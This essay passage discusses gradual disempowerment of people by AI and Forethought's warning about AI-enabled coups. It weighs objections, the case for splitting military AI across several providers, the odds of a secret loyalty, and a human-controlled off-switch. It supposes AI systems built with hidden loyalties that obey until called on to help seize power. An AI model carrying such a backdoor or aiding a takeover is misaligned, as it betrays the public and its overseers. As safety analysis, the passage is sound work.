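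Replacing one AI's components with another's does not address this concern. The operator could reduce the dominant AI's count from 28,000 to 12,000 without people making any additional choices. Anyone who shares the concern should also record how many choices people made or seriously examined, and might prefer that an engineer, rather than another AI system, decide the message format.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it, and so leave out conflict and people's ability to resist. Replaceable components strengthen this objection because they give people who dislike an AI's design a practical way to act. The Pentagon, for example, removed Claude even though many of its staff relied on it. But people have to notice an influence before they can resist it. A public argument over an AI company's contract terms can lead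 to a replacement within months, while a recharging delay is unlikely to provoke organised opposition.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, so people as a group keep their economic power, although it may become concentrated among a few of them. In the grid example, the operator's owners would still have the money and authority to order new controllers. But this argument does not rule out a few people using the AI systems they control against everyone else.

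In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought warns that leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which appear to obey the law until the people they really serve call on them. If one project's AI designed most of a country's military systems, those systems might also share software and therefore vulnerabilities, so an attacker could take over most of them by exploiting a few flaws. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers.

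Its appendix adds that more than one AI project must supply the systems that design military equipment, as well as those that operate it. Even with several manufacturers, a single project that supplied all their AI could subvert everything they make.

It may be impossible to divide the work among enough providers to prevent a coup. Forethought wants each provider's share to be too small for a coup, but notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. If control of 20% of a country's autonomous weapons were sufficient, each provider would have to supply less than that, so at least six would be needed, each using a different AI project's systems. There may not be six projects capable of the work. Adding providers also raises the chance that at least one builds in a secret loyalty. If each had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of six did would be about 11%.

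That risk may be worth taking if no provider could carry out a coup alone, but with only two or three providers, a government might face several possible traitors, each with enough weapons to succeed. Replacing a provider's weapons would also come too late once a coup had begun. Forethought therefore also recommends a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement.
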